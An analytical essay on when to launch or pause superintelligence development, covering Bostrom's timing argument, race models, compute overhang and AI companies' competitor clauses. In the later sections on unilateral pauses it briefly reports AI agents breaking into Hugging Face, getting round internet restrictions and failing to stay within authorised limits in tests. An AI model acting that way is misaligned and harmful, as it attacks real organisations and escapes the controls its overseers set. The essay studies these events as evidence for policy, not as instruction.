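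The case for a later launch would be stronger if living far beyond seventy added little to a person's life, since the old would then have little to gain from a launch and the young could lose a normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects the view that those extra years add little, and suspects that people hold it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might remove.

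#### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. A reader who remembers only the comparison with surgery could easily miss both qualifications.

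Many commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that living people care about more than years of life. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but replied that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch. His reply answers the point about families better than the point about the end of the world, since a failed launch would kill both parents and children and leave no later generations.

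One commenter tested how much this matters by changing the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. Even a modest concern for later generations removes most of the reason to hurry. In the example with a 20% risk, it extends the wait from eight months to about eleven years and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Other commenters thought the paper neglected better ways to save lives, such as research on ageing or preserving people's brains until medicine could revive them. Bostrom does consider a sharp fall in the death rate before launch, and finds that it lengthens the best pause, sometimes by decades if people also care enough about years far in the future. But he does not estimate how likely such a fall is. A 30-year-old who expects effective treatments for ageing by 2060 even without superintelligence has much less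 reason to accept a risky launch than one who expects none.

Bostrom also assumes that a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long life. Several commenters feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence would keep its benefits, or even enslave everyone else. If only half of humanity received the longer life, the average gain would be about half as large, and the risk at which launching stops raising average life expectancy would fall from 97% to about 94%. This limit changes little because 1,400 years is so long, but the half who gained nothing would bear an enormous risk for other people's benefit.

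### Counting all future lives

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes the opposite perspective and counts everyone who might ever live. A civilisation that spread through space could support vastly more people than Earth can, so every year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because an existential catastrophe would eliminate this future rather than just delay it.

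Suppose a good future would last a billion equally valuable years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that value, as much as adding one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Even a tiny reduction in risk would then be worth a delay of centuries. Bostrom, however, describes this as a theoretical result. It shows that lost time itself matters very little, but people who wait still face background risk, so someone who counts all future lives should follow the delay rule with *b*.

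The two papers are consistent, since the 2003 essay accepted that speed matters more to someone who cares only about existing people. Together they show how much the choice of launch date depends on whether we count future people. In the main example, someone who counts only the living and uses Bostrom's death rate might launch within a year, while someone who also counts future people would wait about 18 years. Learning more about AI would not settle that disagreement, because it is about whom to count.

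### Growth and extinction risk

Economists have studied a similar trade-off between risk and prosperity. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considered how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but could cause human extinction in any given year. According to Bostrom, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% each year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people can switch it off whenever they like and keep their gains. Suppose also that they initially value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. If every 10% rise in consumption is equally welcome, so that doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, they should run the AI for about 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a 33% risk of extinction. If doubling consumption instead cuts the value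 of an extra dollar to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%.

The second group stops early because its members soon have most of what they want, and continuing would risk all of it for a little more. Longer lives change this because an extra year of life may matter as much as ever to people who are already rich, even though extra money matters less to them. Jones found that people should tolerate much more cumulative risk if AI also reduces deaths, which is why Bostrom's assumptions about medicine have such a large effect.

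Leopold Aschenbrenner examined growth more generally in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), a paper he later revised with Philip Trammell. They argue that humanity may be passing through a dangerous period in which it can build weapons able to destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth might raise the yearly risk but end this period sooner, so it could improve the chance of long-term survival.

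For example, a hundred years at a yearly risk of 0.3% carries a total risk of about 26%. If growth is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts only fifty years. Even if the yearly risk then rises to 0.45%, the total falls to about 20%. The gain disappears if the yearly risk doubles to 0.6%.

The argument also depends on richer societies spending more on safety, which a race between companies or countries might prevent. It applies mainly to state risks. Creating superintelligence is a step risk, so creating it sooner does not reduce the risk.

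### Whether time makes AI safer

In all these models, waiting helps only if AI risk falls in the meantime. In 2001 Yudkowsky denied that delay would make safe AI easier, partly because he expected extra computing power to shorten AI projects and allow a faster take-off once one began. The AI might also be less intelligent when it first became able to improve itself rapidly.

Computers have improved as he expected. He estimated that a chip in March 2001 could do about a billion operations a second. An H100 does roughly a million times as many, though they are simpler operations. His argument applies less to a halt that also stops chips from improving.

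The evidence since 2001 is mixed. Researchers have learned to make language models much more likely to follow instructions by training them on people's judgements of their answers. They have also learned to identify some of the concepts a model uses internally. But they developed these methods on systems far more capable than any that existed in 2001. This supports Bostrom's view that researchers learn most from advanced systems, and suggests that they would have learned less in the same number of years with no progress in AI.

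After a halt today, however, researchers would be in a better position than they were in 2001. They could continue to study existing models, which they still understand poorly, and many more people now do this work. No one knows how long the work would stay productive, because the hardest problems may appear only in systems more capable than people.

Nobody has a reliable measure of AI risk, so nobody can say whether it falls by 10% a year, by 1%, or not at all. If *b* is small, waiting can be worthwhile even if the risk falls slowly. With AI risk at 20% and *b* at 0.3%, waiting is worthwhile if safety work removes more than about 1.5% of the risk in the first year. If *b* is 0.01%, safety work has to remove only about 0.05%. If only people now alive count, the risk has to fall much faster to justify waiting, because the yearly death rate is much higher than *b*.

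### Chips and methods that build up during a halt

A halt may stop companies from training more powerful AI while chips and algorithms continue to improve. When the halt ends, developers can use all the accumulated improvements at once, which researchers call an *overhang*. Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. AI might then advance explosively, without giving people a chance to adapt to intermediate systems.

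Suppose a halt lasts ten years, chips double in power every two years, and algorithms become 1.2 times as efficient each year because the halt slows research. Chips improve 32-fold and algorithms about sixfold, so a developer could get roughly 200 times as much effective computing power from the same number of chips. If effective computing power had been growing tenfold a year before the halt, that is more than two years of progress, available as soon as the halt ends. If algorithms had kept improving threefold a year during the halt, more than six years of progress would be available.

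An overhang reduces the value of a delay but does not necessarily cancel it. In the main example, waiting ten years cut AI risk from 20% to 7%. If the sudden release of the overhang then doubled that risk to 14%, the total including background risk would be about 16.5%, still below the 20% from launching at once. Waiting would increase the total risk only if the overhang multiplied AI risk by more than about 2.5.

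Governments could also limit the build-up by restricting chip production and research during the halt (the proposed US–China treaty would restrict research). Afterwards, they could raise the limit on training runs in steps. A tenfold increase each year, for instance, would give researchers time to test each new generation of systems. But every company would know that much larger runs were possible, so the pressure to skip steps would be strong.

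### When a pause has no natural end

A temporary halt can also become permanent without anyone choosing it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who stands beside cold water and keeps deciding to get in a little later. A launch would always carry immediate danger and more distant benefits, so each group of officials might reasonably prefer to leave the decision to its successors.

Each time governments renewed a halt, they could guard against this by publishing estimates of how much AI risk had fallen since the last renewal and how much background risk people had faced. In the main example, governments renewing the halt in year five would report a yearly fall in AI risk of more than one percentage point and a background risk of 0.3%, which would be a good reason to continue. By year thirty, the yearly fall would be less than 0.1 points, and officials who still wanted to wait would have to explain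 why.

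## Comparing one developer with its rivals

AI companies already use comparative safety to decide what to build. A company that doubts whether its next system is safe can ask whether stopping would help if competitors would build something similar anyway. In 2001 Yudkowsky used this reasoning against a ban, predicting that outlawed research would pass to groups that cared less about safety. The companies apply it to voluntary pauses, and the less careful group they mean is usually another large company working legally.

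Companies benefit from being compared with a careless rival. Several have published rules for when they may take a rival's behaviour into account.

### What the companies' rules require

In April 2025, OpenAI added such a rule to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous AI capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It first has to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

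Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The announcement refers only to a high-risk system but does not exclude a critical one. The rule's main strength is that it applies only after a rival has released a model. Its main weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, so the rule may change.

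Anthropic had promised to stop training a model if it could not make the model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened.

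The policy still contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
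| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for at most about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Claude led 26% of research in August 2026, which is far short of that.

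None of the three commitments requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which is the case that worries people most. If Anthropic uses such a competitor to justify going ahead at a high level of risk, it has to publish how the two companies' models and protections compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, have to approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

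GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says its authors first reacted rather negatively to the change, but notes that Anthropic was not weakening any existing protections. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had basically replaced firm commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, though he welcomed its honesty about doing so. The old promise was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic could remove it when it became inconvenient.

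Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind takes competitors into account when deciding whether to release a model that criminals could misuse. If similar public models have few protections, it considers the added risk from its own release likely to be low. Other factors include how well its own protections work and how often such harm has happened before. The passage does not add conditions like OpenAI's.

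Google DeepMind's list of deployment factors for models that can automate AI research does not include competitors' models, though the company may still compare its security with theirs. There is a good reason to treat misuse and loss of control differently. A criminal whom one company turns away can use another company's model, so one more unprotected model may add little risk. But each new system that might escape human control adds its own chance of disaster, even if other companies have built equally dangerous ones.

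### Why each company can be right and all of them wrong

Suppose ten developers each add an independent 2% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is then 18.3% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If one developer stops, the total falls only to 16.6%. But if its customers move to the least careful rival, and that rival expands so fast that its risk rises from 2% to 5%, the total rises to 19.2%. In that case, each developer would be right that stopping alone would make the world more dangerous, even though the risk would be zero if all ten stopped.

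Misuse leads to the same problem. Suppose there is a 2% chance that terrorists will cause a catastrophe if they can get help from any of ten similar models. Each developer can conclude that protecting its own model would change nothing, because terrorists could use one of the other nine. But if all ten developers protected their models, the danger would disappear. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some protections benefit society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones.

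OpenAI's rule limits how far standards can fall, because the company has to stay more protective than its rival. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival with an equally capable model blocks 60%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 70% and argue that attackers would have used the rival anyway. If other companies had the same rule, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI did not mention in its announcement any duty to raise the standard again if the rival improves.

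Anthropic's commitments could fail in a similar way if every company adopted them. Two companies a month apart would both lack clear evidence of a lead, so neither would have to delay. If both had weak protections, neither would have to match the other's. Both could continue without breaking any commitment, even if each would have stopped if the other had stopped first.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined how competition affects caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, *n* teams race to build the first superintelligence. Each team draws a random ability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

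Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. The teams do not care who wins if *e* is 0, and they consider losing to a safe rival as bad as a catastrophe if *e* is 1.

First assume that no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, by *d*, its chance of winning rises by about *d*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is *dse*/*μ*. The cut makes a catastrophe more likely only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected cost is *d*/*n*. Teams cut safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

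*s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

If this is greater than 1, teams take full precautions. Having more teams reduces safety because each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. Hostility also reduces safety because it makes losing worse.

If all the teams know each other's abilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team could overtake it by choosing *s* minus the lead. The second team prefers to let the leader win as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least that high, so the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe when *μ* is 1.

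| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | No team knows any abilities | All teams know all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Teams' knowledge of each other's abilities raises the risk here because leads are often small, and a team that knows it is barely ahead can take few precautions without losing its lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman called this result surprising. It doesn't cover knowledge of rivals' precautions, so inspectors who confirmed that a rival was being careful, without revealing how close it was to success, would not necessarily raise the risk.

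The risk falls when ability matters more than safety does. If *μ* is 2 instead of 1, five fully hostile teams that know nothing about each other face a 60% risk instead of 80%. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected safety work to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as building the rest of an AI. He thought differences in funding and talent would usually matter more, so a careless project would not have a huge advantage. If he was right, *μ* is large and competition does much less harm.

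*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. With a fixed number of chips, a ten-month project would then take about twelve months. A company with a six-month lead would still be ahead after this two-month delay, but a company with a one-month lead would fall behind. Making a superintelligence safe might cause a much longer delay than monitoring today's models.

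The model leaves out a lot. It has only one winner, whereas AI companies can earn large profits from second place, so losing is less bad for them. The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, while real companies may underestimate the danger and cut more than the model predicts. Finally, the teams choose their safety levels separately, with no agreements or regulators, so the model describes a race that nobody tries to change.

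### Attempts to change what rivals do

A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei followed it with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators based inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

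The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

Altman's promise is limited but useful evidence that one company can change another's plans. However, evaluators do not by themselves slow a company down, so a company gives up much less by matching this commitment than by matching a pause. Evaluators may be more important for giving each company reliable evidence about the others. Without that evidence, Anthropic could rarely tell whether its own commitments about competitors applied.

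OpenAI also asked for international standards, partly because no company gains by being careful alone. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* describes a September post in which the company argued that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. But competitors that agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, and Business Today also mentions accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are slowing AI progress to control the market. Government approval would reduce the legal risk, and a government could also bind companies that refused to join.

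On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Better controls may prevent accidents, but they do not stop a company from speeding up when a rival does, and no Chinese company signed.

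In November Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI and called for the whole industry to change course. In a reply quoted by Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiated a deal with China. His criticism is fair, but a call for collective action is not necessarily hypocritical. In the example with ten developers, a developer can reasonably want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Wang could have shown that his call was sincere by saying what Meta would do if the others agreed.

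### Whether companies will stop alone

Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in early 2026 that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. Several companies then slowed down on their own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI found that a new system, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cyberattack ability. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

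OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

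These decisions show that companies sometimes stop alone, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for long enough to prevent an intelligence explosion or make one safe. Two weeks is only about 8% of a six-month lead, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it ended the August hold. The companies also had ordinary business reasons to stop, because their systems had attacked real organisations and could have done so again. Abandoning a planned release is a greater sacrifice than a short pause, because customers may go elsewhere.

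A company would provide much better evidence by staying paused while a rival overtook it. The condition for restarting also matters. In September, OpenAI made restarting depend on additional safeguards rather than a date, which is the right kind of condition, but the company itself judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. If successive pauses became shorter as competitors caught up, we should conclude that companies pause unilaterally only when they lose little by it.

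### When a rival's behaviour is not fixed

Comparing a system with its rivals is most reasonable when nobody can change what the rivals have done. For example, a company that has released a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. The comparison is less reasonable when it relies on a prediction of what a rival will do next year, because the rival may be making the same prediction about the first company. If each speeds up because it expects the other to, both predictions come true, even if neither wanted a race.

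A comparison is therefore suspect if it relies on a rival's expected behaviour and the developer could influence that behaviour. Suppose a developer faces a 10% risk of catastrophe if it goes ahead, 20% if it stops and a careless rival continues, and 3% if both stop. By the break-even rule for bans, stopping first is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 59% likely to follow. But the developer can also continue while offering to stop if the rival does. Even if the rival is only 30% likely to accept, the offer lowers the overall risk from 10% to 7.9%.

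The rival might accept the offer and secretly continue. In this example, the offer still reduces the risk unless more than about 41% of acceptances are false, so inspections do not have to be perfect. Negotiations can also take time, but a developer that continues its work during them loses little by negotiating.

A developer that justifies a dangerous system by pointing to its rivals should be able to say which rivals it has asked to stop, on what terms, and what they replied. Anthropic's policy comes closest to this. It requires the company to report its dealings with other developers and policymakers when it uses this argument, but does not require it to offer its rivals terms for stopping.
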